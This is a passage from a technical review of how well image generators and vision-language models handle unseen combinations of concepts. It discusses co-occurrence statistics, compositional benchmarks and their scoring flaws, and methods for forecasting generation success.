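They calculated PMI for pairs drawn from the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They then chose 200,000 pairs, each consisting of an object for CLIP to identify and an accompanying concept, and used an image generator to draw each pair. In a second test, they pasted small pictures of the accompanying objects onto real photographs. They also tested LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures by passing the output of CLIP's image network to a language model. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between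 the 5% of examples with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

| Test | Correlation with PMI | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pictures | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA, questions about text in photographs | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, open-ended questions about photographs | 0.62 | 15 points |

The correlations are weaker in LLaVA, but the accuracy gaps are no smaller. The gap on generated pictures fell only from 14.8 points in the smallest version of CLIP to 13.4 in the largest.

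The correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over groups of images, because CLIP's answer to any single image is either right or wrong. Qu and Xie describe the 14-point accuracy gap as 30% in relative terms, which implies accuracies of about 47% and 33% if they measured it from the higher figure. With equal numbers of images from the two groups, a forecaster who used those accuracies as probabilities would expect a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.240 for one who predicted 0.40 for every image. PMI therefore shows which groups of pairs are harder on average, but it is little help in predicting whether CLIP will get a single image right.

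If the image generator drew rare pairs badly, that could also have contributed to the gap in the generated pictures. The pasted pictures are a better test here because the generator didn't have to combine anything, and the gap was still 10 points. One plausible cause is that CLIP uses the accompanying object as a clue, so it recognizes a broom more easily when the picture also shows a kitchen than when it shows a rifle.

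### Do pair counts matter for an unseen pair?

Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP understands each object independently, while Qu and Xie conclude that it has trouble separating concepts that usually appear together. The results are more compatible than the conclusions. If N is the number of captions, the definition of PMI can be rearranged as

ln(pair count) = ln(count of a) + ln(count of b) + PMI − ln N

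Wiedemer and colleagues' geometric mean uses the first two terms, and PMI is the remaining term. The single counts and PMI can both affect accuracy. Wiedemer and colleagues did not test PMI as a second predictor, and Qu and Xie did not report how much the single counts would add to their predictor.

For pairs that never appeared together, word frequency and pointwise mutual information (PMI) give opposite rankings. In a collection of 400 million captions, two words that appear 100,000 times each would appear together about 25 times by chance, so a count of zero is surprising and their PMI is low. Two words that appear 1,000 times each would appear together 0.0025 times, so a count of zero is expected and their PMI is higher. PMI would therefore rank the pair of rarer words higher. Wiedemer and colleagues found the reverse: success on unseen combinations rose with the frequency of the objects.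 Qu and Xie reduce this distortion by leaving out rare words and smoothing the counts, but don't remove it.

Forecasts for unseen pairs should therefore start with the single counts. To test whether PMI adds anything, one could fit both predictors to the same unseen pairs and score their forecasts on other unseen pairs. The answer may also depend on the task. Wiedemer and colleagues' combinations came from ordinary photographs, while Qu and Xie's included unlikely ones, such as a muffin on a rifle.

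### From recognition to generation

All the results so far concern recognition. They might also hold for some image generators, because early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, but neither study of combinations tested this.

Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 image generators on single concepts and found a log-linear link between a concept's frequency and an aesthetic score. The score is a program's estimate of how attractive a picture is, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird can score well. Human ratings showed less consistent trends, so the researchers ran a small study. They generated portraits of 360 public figures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and six people compared the portraits with real photographs. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of how often each name appeared in captions. This is better evidence than the aesthetic scores,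 but it covers only one model and one kind of concept.

Verma and colleagues found a relationship closer to a threshold. They generated 1,000 images for each of several hundred people and art styles and measured their similarity to the training images. Similarity stayed low for names with few training images, then jumped. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the jump came at 112 training images for classical artists, 198 for modern artists, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. Politicians may need fewer images than celebrities because they appear alone in about twice as many. The model did not reproduce the face of Cacee Cobb, a celebrity with 706 training images, well above the threshold. She was the only person in just six of them. This resembles the failure in Okawa and colleagues' experiment, where blue appeared only on small triangles. A forecaster should therefore check both how often a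 concept appears and what appears with it.

For combinations, the evidence from generators is mostly indirect. Of 1,000 LAION captions examined in *ConceptMix* (2024), 476 mentioned a colour and 269 a style, but only 24 mentioned a shape and 20 a spatial relation. Image generators were better at colours and styles than at shapes and spatial relations. But frequency probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because spatial relations were the hardest task in MOSAIC even though its training sets for the three tasks were about the same size.

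Other studies offer frequency as an explanation without testing it pair by pair. *RADIANCE* (2026) suggests that a request for a dolphin with thorns produces an ordinary dolphin because generation tends towards common pairings. *DOS* (2025) links trouble with several objects to LAION-400M's captions, over 63% of which contain fewer than three noun phrases. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require comparing the co-occurrence frequency of many pairs with a generator's joint accuracy on each.

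### What models draw by default

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross et al., 2025) compares a generator with its own training images. The benchmark covers 30 everyday objects and 494 attributes. Prompts that name only the object, such as "a table in a living room", show what the model draws by default. Prompts that add an attribute, such as "a glass table in a living room", show what it can draw on request. A second model scores how strongly each picture shows each attribute. The final score for "glass" is its average score minus the average for the other materials.

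The researchers calculated these scores for a generator's default pictures and for the 12 million captioned images they had trained it on. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 across all object-attribute pairs. If most bowls in the training images are ceramic, the generator usually draws a ceramic bowl when the prompt doesn't specify a material. Using the same model to score both sets may have raised the correlation somewhat, since any bias towards "ceramic" would affect both.

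An attribute's frequency in training images is strongly linked to how often a model draws it by default, but it doesn't show whether the model can draw it on request. Several generators almost never drew glass tables or military aircraft by default, yet did so when asked. Stable Diffusion 3.5, on the other hand, drew birds with closed wings by default but struggled when prompted for them. A possible reason is that photographers rarely mention closed wings in captions, so the model has many examples of the attribute but few that connect it to the words. If so, success on request depends on the captions as well as on how often the attribute appears in the images.

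Requests to leave something out are an extreme case. When asked for a bed "without pillows", all the models that Teotia and colleagues tested tended to draw pillows anyway. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025) traces such failures partly to training data that contains almost no explicit negation. Photographs of beds without pillows may be common, but few captions would mention that the pillows are missing.

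### Conceptual blindspots

Some failures also occur with concepts that the training data contain. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each image with a few entries from a large dictionary of visual features. Theirs had 32,000 entries, which they treat as concepts. They took 10,000 captioned images, had four text-to-image models generate new pictures from the captions, and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the real and generated images:

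δ = σ(average strength in generated images − average strength in real images)

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no difference. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

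Plain white space is common on the web, yet all four models failed to reproduce it on documents, even when the caption called for it. Other blindspots were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. Across all concepts, the δ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Bohacek and colleagues list the web collection LAION-5B as the source of training data for all four models. If so, a count from that collection can't explain why one model draws a concept and another doesn't.

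Frequency still mattered on average. Concepts that were rare in the 10,000 real images deviated most in the generated ones, especially among the suppressed concepts. A high count therefore lowers the risk of a blindspot but doesn't rule one out. The method measures individual visual features, so it doesn't show whether a model can combine two concepts it draws well separately.

### When the training data is secret

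Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial image generators, but they can count concepts in a public collection. This works surprisingly well because collections taken from the web resemble each other. Udandarao and colleagues compared four public collections and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of each pair. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that DALL·E 3, whose training data is secret, also had trouble with concepts that had low estimated counts, such as the bank swallow.

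Qu and Xie tested the substitution for pairs by repeating the LLaVA experiment with OpenAI's version of CLIP, whose training data is secret, while still using PMI values from LAION-400M. The correlations were 0.76 for questions about text and 0.73 for open-ended questions, slightly higher than with the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M itself. The gaps were 10 and 13 points. However, LAION-400M is an unusually good substitute because its creators designed it to imitate OpenAI's data. A company that licenses private photographs or rewrites its captions may have quite different counts.

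If a model's weights are public but its training data isn't, its internal features may help identify which attributes were rare in training. *RAIGen* (2026) looks for such attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL by searching for features that rarely activate. In a test on artificial data with known frequencies, rarely active features usually corresponded to rare attributes, but in real models, activation frequency alone was not enough to identify rare attributes.

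Public counts can't establish that a combination is absent from a closed model's training data. If a combination never appears in 400 million captions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400 million, the usual 95% upper limit for a count of zero. At that rate, an undisclosed collection of 5 billion captions drawn from the same sources could contain it about 37 times.

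## What do tests of current image models show about new combinations?

Evaluators who can't search a model's training data can still prompt the model for unusual pictures and check the output. Compositional benchmarks do this with hundreds of written prompts that combine objects, colours, numbers and positions. Forecasters can use the results as base rates for different kinds of prompt, but they can't confirm from them that any particular combination was absent from training.

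### Scoring a blue cow and a red bench

Given the request "a photo of a blue cow and a red bench", a model might draw a blue cow beside a brown bench.

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, check such pictures with an object detector, a network that outlines objects and labels them:

1. The detector lists the objects it finds with a confidence above 0.3. If the cow or the bench is missing, the picture fails.
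2. A program crops the picture to each object and paints the background grey.
3. CLIP compares each crop with texts such as "a photo of a red bench" and "a photo of a brown bench" and picks the closest.
4. The picture passes only if both objects and both colours are right, so the brown bench fails.

The program checks requests about position by comparing the centres of the two objects, and requests about number by counting the objects. GenEval has 553 prompts, and each model generates four images per prompt.

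Most newer benchmarks have a vision-language model answer questions about each picture. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions. In TIFA, a language model splits the request into questions, and the score is the share answered correctly. With one question each for the cow, its colour, the bench and its colour, a picture with only the bench's colour wrong would get 75%. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole request, and the score is the probability of "yes". T2I-CompBench covers attributes, relations and numbers, and researchers have scored it in several ways. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model marked each picture from 1 to 100, so a picture with a brown bench might lose only some of the marks.

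*ConceptMix* builds each request from a list of concepts. A program draws one object at random and then k further concepts from eight categories, including colours, textures, styles and spatial relations. The cow plus "blue", "bench" and "red" would be a request with k = 3. The language model GPT-4o turns the concepts into a sentence, rejecting impossible requests, such as a triangle-shaped person, but keeping odd ones, such as a horse with a glass texture. GPT-4o then answers one yes-or-no question per concept about the generated picture. The picture scores 1 if all k + 1 answers are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so the one with the brown bench scores 0. GPT-4o's answers matched those of the majority of human judges on 91% of questions about objects but only 73% of those about spatial relations.

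### Saturation and benchmark drift

In 2023, the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 61% overall on GenEval, but 35% on pairs of coloured objects and 13% on positions. Recent models score about 90% overall, and *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly revises its pictures, reaches 94%.

The detector makes many of the remaining errors. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight models and compared them with GenEval's scores:

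| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Gemini scores 6 points below Qwen-Image on GenEval, although human judges rated Gemini slightly higher. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap between GenEval scores and human judgments benchmark drift. GenEval's object detector was trained on everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by a 2025 model as a bench. *EPIC* (2026) reports the same problem with a newer system. GenEval failed 227 of that system's pictures, but the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct.

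Gemini's human-rated score rose to 96.7% when a language model first added detail to the prompts. Current models can therefore draw nearly everything in GenEval's prompts, and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

### Longer requests

GenEval 2 uses longer prompts. Its 800 prompts combine 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations and the numbers two to seven, mostly at random. One contains "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Kamath and colleagues call each object, attribute, number or relation an atom, and each prompt contains 3 to 10 atoms.

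Qwen-Image did best in late 2025, again with expanded prompts. Human judges found 85.3% of its atoms correct but only 35.8% of its pictures fully correct. If errors were independent, that rate would give about 38% fully correct pictures, so multiplying the accuracies predicts the overall benchmark result quite well. On the longest prompts, the four newest models rarely got everything right. They drew most objects and attributes correctly but had trouble with numbers, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time.

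GenEval 2's automatic score is higher than its human score. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each atom is correct, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If three atoms have a probability of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.64, even though the chance that the whole image is correct is at most 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6% by this method and 31.0% with human judges.

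### Second attempts and corrections

All these scores depend on how many attempts a model gets and whether anything corrects its mistakes. Jaiswal and colleagues tested both repeated attempts and correction on ConceptMix. In the simpler method, a model generates 12 or 16 separate pictures and a vision-language model picks the best. In iterative refinement, a vision-language model compares the first picture with the request and writes an instruction for an image editor. After each edit, the vision-language model can continue, undo the last change, start again or stop. When the request was for a tiny red carrot inside a huge metallic bee in a cubist style, the first picture wasn't cubist and the second had the carrot outside the bee. Two more edits put the carrot inside and strengthened the style.

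The table shows the share of requests for which each method got every concept right when both used the same number of image operations. The refinement results come from combining eight or six rounds of editing with two parallel attempts.

| Model and method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, best of 16 | 92.8% | 74.3% | 60.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen-Image, refinement | 96.5% | 87.4% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
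| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, best of 12 | 93.8% | 86.6% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, refinement | 93.8% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1, best of 12 | 94.2% | 88.1% | 71.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-Image-1, refinement | 97.7% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 61.9% |

In 2024, several models scored below 25% on ConceptMix at k = 3 and below 10% at k = 4. Scores have risen since then, partly because models have improved and partly because some results allow extra attempts. On a sample of requests with k from 5 to 7, Qwen-Image succeeded 32.3% of the time with one attempt, 52.1% with the best of 16 attempts and 69.6% with refinement.

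The gain from 16 separate attempts is surprisingly small. If every request had a 32.3% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 16 pictures would be right more than 99% of the time. Either some requests fail almost every time, or the vision-language model often picks the wrong picture. Refinement avoids the first problem because no single step has to produce the whole combination. For example, once the picture has a metallic bee, the editor only has to add a carrot.

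A test that allows only one attempt can therefore understate what a system can do, much as ordinary prompts failed to reveal the hidden capabilities of Park and colleagues' models. But refinement also relies on the editor and the vision-language model, so its success doesn't show that the image model could already produce the combination by itself.

### The hardest requests of 2026

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) used AI to help write 801 prompts to find where the best models fail. One prompt is for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun.

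Each prompt has its own grading program. It starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard questions, a vision-language model marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die or a line extending the compass needle. Ordinary code then counts the boxes or checks whether the line meets the sun. On 117 hard questions, this method raised agreement with human judges from 68.4% to 91.5%.

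| Model | All hard questions correct | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (writes code that draws the picture) | 40.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (writes code that draws the picture) | 37.5% | 52.4% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 29.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| FLUX.2 pro | 6.3% | 15.0% |
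| FLUX.2 dev (public weights) | 3.5% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (public weights) | 1.3% | 4.5% |

Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, did best among the image models. It met every hard constraint in 41.5% of prompts about written text, but the rate was only 17.1% for quantity and precision, 13.1% for physical consistency and 11.2% for spatial reasoning.

Some of these failures happen before drawing begins. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, and its score on prompts that require a calculation rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. An image model may be able to draw the dice once the prompt states which numbers they should show. The spatial reasoning score fell from 18.4% to 12.5% with rewriting, so that weakness is more likely to lie in the drawing.

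The prompts were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the low scores don't show how often models succeed at new combinations in general. The comparison may also overstate how well weaker models perform, because Hu and colleagues leave out a picture if the grader can't locate the evidence, and this happened more often with models that scored poorly.

A test from August 2026 gives a much more favorable impression. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) had a language model rate how hard written descriptions of real photographs would be to draw, then used 48 with the highest difficulty rating. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The top two mostly lost points for wrong counts and malformed objects. The other two more often garbled written text, and Ideogram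 also left out requested elements.

The gap between FLUX.2's 82.3 here and the 6.3% for FLUX.2 pro on GenOlympiad comes partly from the scoring. Abdoli and colleagues give each requirement a weight, add the weights of those the picture meets, and subtract penalties for visible errors. For a car-shaped mailbox with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD.", FLUX.2 lost 10 of 54 points because the mailbox didn't look like a car, and another 17 in penalties. The picture still scored 50%, even though it missed the main point of the request. The grader also gave the sign credit for showing exactly the right address, then deducted 6 points for garbled characters on it.

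Every prompt describes an existing photograph, so none of the requested combinations is new, and the photographs themselves could be in a model's training data. The test therefore measures how well models follow detailed descriptions more than how well they recombine attributes.

### Large numbers and exact sizes

Models have trouble with numbers in nearly all these benchmarks. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five public models for pictures containing between 2 and 30 of an everyday object, using prompts such as "a photo of twelve desks". People who hadn't seen the prompts counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures.

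For requests of more than ten objects, the share of exactly correct pictures does little to distinguish a model whose counts roughly track the requested number from one whose counts are unrelated to it, because both will usually be wrong. Yue and Vance therefore generated several pictures from the same random noise, changing only the requested number. Among pairs of pictures with different object counts, they measured how often the larger request produced more objects. A model whose counts were unrelated to the request would score about 50%. For comparison, they simulated an estimator that multiplies the requested number by a random factor.

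| Model | Larger request gave more, 2–8 | Larger request gave more, 12–25 | Exact count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

When prompts asked for small numbers of objects, the number drawn by all five models followed the number requested. Above ten, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still followed the request loosely, while FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium hardly did. These results come from 16 kinds of object, so small differences between models could be chance. Scores based on the size of the error can be even more misleading than scores based on exact matches. For example, a model that drew 16 objects regardless of the number requested would have a lower average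 error than the looser of the two simulated estimators.

When asked in words alone for a large group of objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the requested number in 4% of pictures. This rose to 59% when Yue and Vance arranged that many copies of the object in a grid, added noise and let the model finish the picture. The model evidently doesn't get a usable number from the words "twenty-five", so a request for 25 desks is more like a request with the number missing than a new combination of two values the model has learned.

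Sethi and colleagues found a similar failure with size. They asked eight released models for red circles of a stated number, position or size, and for red arrows pointing in a stated direction. FLUX.2 klein scored highest on number (58%), position (89.4%) and direction (74.4%). None of the models followed the requested size. When the requested diameter grew by 100 pixels, the drawn diameter grew by between 1 and 8 pixels. PixArt-α got 31.7% of sizes right, but this was within the range expected from shuffling the requests among its pictures.

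Describing size in words is a likely cause of the poor results, since diffusion models trained from scratch with sizes given as numbers drew those sizes well. In a single training run, Sethi and colleagues replaced the number with a sentence encoded by CLIP. The model still drew every size in its training data, but its accuracy on sizes between those was 13.3%, compared with 96.8% for models given the number directly.

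### New combination or familiar picture?

Even a perfect benchmark score does not show whether the model combined known parts or reproduced an image from its training data. Sethi and colleagues raise this objection to all tests of models whose training data is hidden.

GenEval includes a check on how well a model could score by recalling existing images. Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5 billion captioned images, for the real pictures that CLIP rated closest to each prompt, and scored them the same way as generated images.

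| Request | Real pictures that passed |
|---|---|
| One object | 89% |
| One object in a stated colour | 62% |
| A stated number of objects | 37% |
| Two objects | 22% |
| Two objects in stated positions | 3% |
| Two objects, each in a stated colour | 0% |

A model could thus pass most of the single-colour prompts by producing pictures like those in its training data. It is much less likely to succeed with two coloured objects by recalling whole pictures, though this remains possible because CLIP may have missed suitable pictures and the newest models were trained on other collections. Even if no training picture shows both objects in the requested colours, the training data may include each coloured object separately.

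Researchers who study language models have used a counting argument to avoid searching the training data. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, draw k skills at random from a list of N and ask a model for a text that uses all of them. The number of possible sets grows very quickly. With 100 skills, for example, there are about 75 million sets of five. If a share r of the sets appears in training and the model passes a share s of random tests, recall can account for at most r. Its success rate on unseen sets must then be at least

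(s − r) / (1 − r)

If training covered 10% of the skill sets and the model passed 40% of the tests, it would have to succeed on at least a third of the unseen sets. Yu and colleagues use a calculation of this general kind to conclude that GPT-4's results with five skills suggest combinations it had not seen in training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) instead controls part of the training by fine-tuning models on texts that combine up to three skills. It then tests them with up to five, including skills left out of the fine-tuning.

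*ConceptMix* applies the argument to images, on the grounds that its millions of possible prompts make memorization impossible. But a few million combinations could easily fit in a collection of 5 billion images. The number has to be much larger, and whether it is depends on the benchmark:

| Request | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| GenEval: one object in one colour | 880 |
| GenEval: two objects in different colours | 347,600 |
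| GenEval 2: two objects, each with a number and an attribute | 9.1 million |
| GenEval 2: three objects, each with a number and an attribute | 12.4 billion |

Only the last kind of request has more possible combinations than LAION-5B has images. Even there, 5 billion images, each showing a different combination, would cover 40% of the possibilities, and current models succeed on far fewer than 40% of such long requests. On these benchmarks, the counting argument could therefore rule out recall only for requests that models mostly fail.

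ConceptMix at k = 7 looks more promising, because Qwen-Image got about half of its requests right with the best of 16 attempts. A list of only 100 concepts would allow 186 billion sets of eight. If each of 5 billion training images showed one set, r would be under 3%, and the success rate on unseen sets would have to be at least 48%. But a picture usually shows many things at once. One with 15 of the listed concepts contains 6,435 sets of eight, so about 29 million such pictures could in theory cover every set. Real photographs repeat the same common scenes and would cover far fewer, so many of the successes were probably new combinations. However, that conclusion depends on what the photographs show, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that information.

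A set of eight concepts can be new even when every pair within it is familiar, but a forecaster usually wants to know about one unusual pair, such as a blue cow. GenEval's lists allow only 880 pairings of an object with a colour, too few for counting alone to show that any of them was missing from billions of images.

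## Can success be forecast before an image is made?

A benchmark score gives the same base rate for every request of a given kind. Several research teams have tried to improve on this by predicting how well a model will handle a particular prompt. But they predict how relevant or attractive people will find the pictures, and a picture can score well on either measure even if it gets the requested combination of attributes wrong.

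### Predicting difficulty from the prompt

*PQPP* (Poesina, Costache and colleagues, 2024) collects 10,200 prompts to test such predictions. Of these, 10,000 are captions of everyday photographs and 200 come from DrawBench, a set written to test image generators. Two models, GLIDE and SDXL, generated two pictures for each prompt, and 147 people rated the pictures. A picture earned 2 points if it showed more than half of the concepts in the prompt, 1 if it showed fewer, 0 if it showed none and −1 if it looked unrealistic. A prompt's score is roughly the average for its pictures.

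The researchers trained several predictors on about 6,000 prompts and tested them on 2,080 others. The table shows how strongly each predictor's output correlated with the human scores.

| Predictor | What it receives | GLIDE | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Prompt | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| BERT, a language model | Prompt | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| CLIP | Prompt and pictures | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Network that compares the pictures with each other | Pictures | 0.55 | 0.16 |

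BERT did nearly as well as CLIP, although it used only the prompt. Based on the squared correlations, the prompt alone accounts for 32% of the variation for GLIDE, rising to 42% with the pictures. For SDXL, the figures are only 8% and 14%. Some of the remaining variation comes from the raters, who agreed only moderately on the four categories.

The predictors learned more about one generator than about prompts in general. When Poesina and colleagues trained BERT on ratings of GLIDE's pictures and tested it on SDXL's, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.15. In the other direction, it fell from 0.57 to 0.17. Unfamiliar kinds of prompt were also a problem. After training on the photograph captions alone, BERT's correlation on DrawBench was 0.24 for GLIDE and 0.17 for SDXL, while CLIP, which was given the pictures, reached about 0.41 for both. Forecasting unseen combinations is more like this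 second case, because the combinations are deliberately unusual.

The prediction also depends heavily on wording. Rephrasing a caption about small giraffes between larger ones raised BERT's predicted score from 0.30 to between 1.08 and 1.48, although the requested scene stayed essentially the same. This sensitivity can help a user who wants a better prompt, but an evaluator forecasting whether the model can draw a combination has to fix the wording in advance.

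Even a perfect prediction of these scores would not forecast joint accuracy. The instructions to the raters count five concepts in "a white dog catches a Frisbee in its mouth": white, dog, catch, Frisbee and mouth. If the dog is brown, the picture still shows four of the five and earns full marks, even though a test of recombination would check whether the dog is white.

### Predicting preference from the starting noise

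A diffusion model can succeed on a prompt with one starting noise and fail with another. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict an image's PickScore from the prompt and the noise, before any image is generated. PickScore is an estimate of how much people would like an image, produced by a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. For each of four public models, they generated 20 images for each of 5,000 prompts and held back a tenth of the prompts for testing.

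The network can also predict a prompt's average PickScore without using the noise. Its average error was below 4% for every model, but small errors are easier to achieve because PickScores hardly vary. Nearly all the prompt averages lie between 17 and 27. The last column of the table gives the estimated error of guessing the overall average every time, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

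| Model | Rank correlation | Average error | Error of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| DreamShaper | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| SDXL | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.05 |

The constant guess would be off by about 5%, so the network removes between a quarter and two-fifths of the error. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than readers might expect from an error "under 4%".

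Success is harder to predict from the noise than from the prompt. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between a noise's scores on different prompts, so no noise is good for prompts in general. Kim and Mills (2026) compared three predictor designs in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*. The best one's predictions for DreamShaper had a rank correlation of 0.59 with PickScore and 0.73 with another preference score, HPSv2. But these correlations reflect differences between prompts as well as between noises. When the predictor chose the most promising of 100 noises for each prompt, the average PickScore rose only from 22.60 to 22.61, so the predictor evidently ranks prompts much better than noises.

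Such predictions can be very fast. On one type of graphics processor, two of Kim and Mills' designs ranked 100 noises for SDXL in less than a tenth of a second, while generating one image took over six seconds. The third design uses the generator's attention map, which records how each part of the noise relates to each word. It took about 14 seconds for 100 noises and gave worse results.

### Preference and correctness

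Kim and colleagues' results show that preference has little to do with correct combinations. In SDXL, choosing noises by predicted PickScore raised the average of a third preference score, ImageReward, from 58 to 81 on one set of prompts. On GenEval, the same method changed the overall score by less than one percentage point in each of the four models. SDXL's score for two objects in stated colours fell from 21.5% to 19.5%.

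Preference scores can also rank the same pictures differently. Kim and Mills compared SDXL's ordinary pictures for 100 prompts with pictures generated from noises that their predictors had chosen. Depending on the predictor, the picture from the chosen noise scored higher on HPSv2 for 52 to 58 prompts, but on all four preference scores for only 12 to 16. For "Four dogs on the street", the picture with the highest PickScore showed three dogs, and one of the pictures with four dogs had the lowest ImageReward score.

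An evaluator could use the same design but train the network to predict correctness instead of a preference score. People or rules would label each training picture by whether it showed every requested value. The network would then need testing on combinations absent from the generator's training data, which neither preference study identified.

### Identical training, different models

Even a forecaster who knows exactly what a model trained on may be unable to predict what it will draw. Sethi and colleagues trained each of their two-attribute models six times on the same combinations, changing only the random seed. For colour with count, this is how accurately the models drew the requested number of objects in unseen combinations:

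| Nominal coverage | Average count accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38.2% | 42.2 points |
| 50% | 37.7% | 3.5 points |
| 75% | 97.4% | 6.5 points |

Average accuracy is almost the same at 25% and 50% coverage, but the individual runs differ. Every run at 50% was mediocre, while the spread at 25% is so large that at least one run must have scored above 75% and at least one below 15%, since accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%. An evaluator who knew only the coverage would have no reason to expect the high score rather than the low one.

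Shape and colour behaved similarly. Models trained on eight of the 32 pairs averaged 38.4%, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points over three runs, whereas models trained on 24 pairs scored 100% in every run. High coverage can therefore support a confident forecast, but always predicting success would then be just as accurate.

Good results on the training values don't reveal which runs will fail elsewhere. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to draw an arrow at any angle between 45° and 315°, then asked for angles outside that range. All ten were accurate within the range, with average errors of about 0.3°. Outside it, they split into three groups:

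| Number of runs | Average error outside the range | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below 2° | Correct at nearly every angle |
| 3 | 8° to 15° | Moderate errors |
| 3 | 43° to 59° | Broke down near 0°, where one drew X-shaped blobs |

This experiment tests extrapolation, so the same split may not occur with new combinations. But it shows that ten models can look identical on everything an evaluator has checked and still differ greatly on a new request.

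Sethi and colleagues also fitted a statistical formula for extrapolation accuracy to 103 results from models with different designs. The type of attribute and the design of the network accounted for 54% of the variation. Adding each model's accuracy on new values inside the training range raised this only to 55%. They calculated both figures on the results used to fit the formula, and warn that the figures don't show how well it would predict accuracy for new designs.

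### How a proper test would work

None of these four studies recorded probabilities for named unseen combinations in a large model and then scored them. An evaluator could do so with existing tools, given a model whose training data is open to search:

1. Draw combinations at random from a list of objects and attributes, and keep those that appear in neither the captions nor, as far as a tagging program can tell, the images. Random choice prevents the evaluator from picking famous failures.
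2. Fix the wording of each prompt, the number of images and the definition of success.
3. Generate images for half of the combinations and use the results to calibrate the forecasting rules.
4. Record every rule's probability for each combination in the other half, and publish the list.
5. Generate those images, and have people who haven't seen the forecasts check every requested value.

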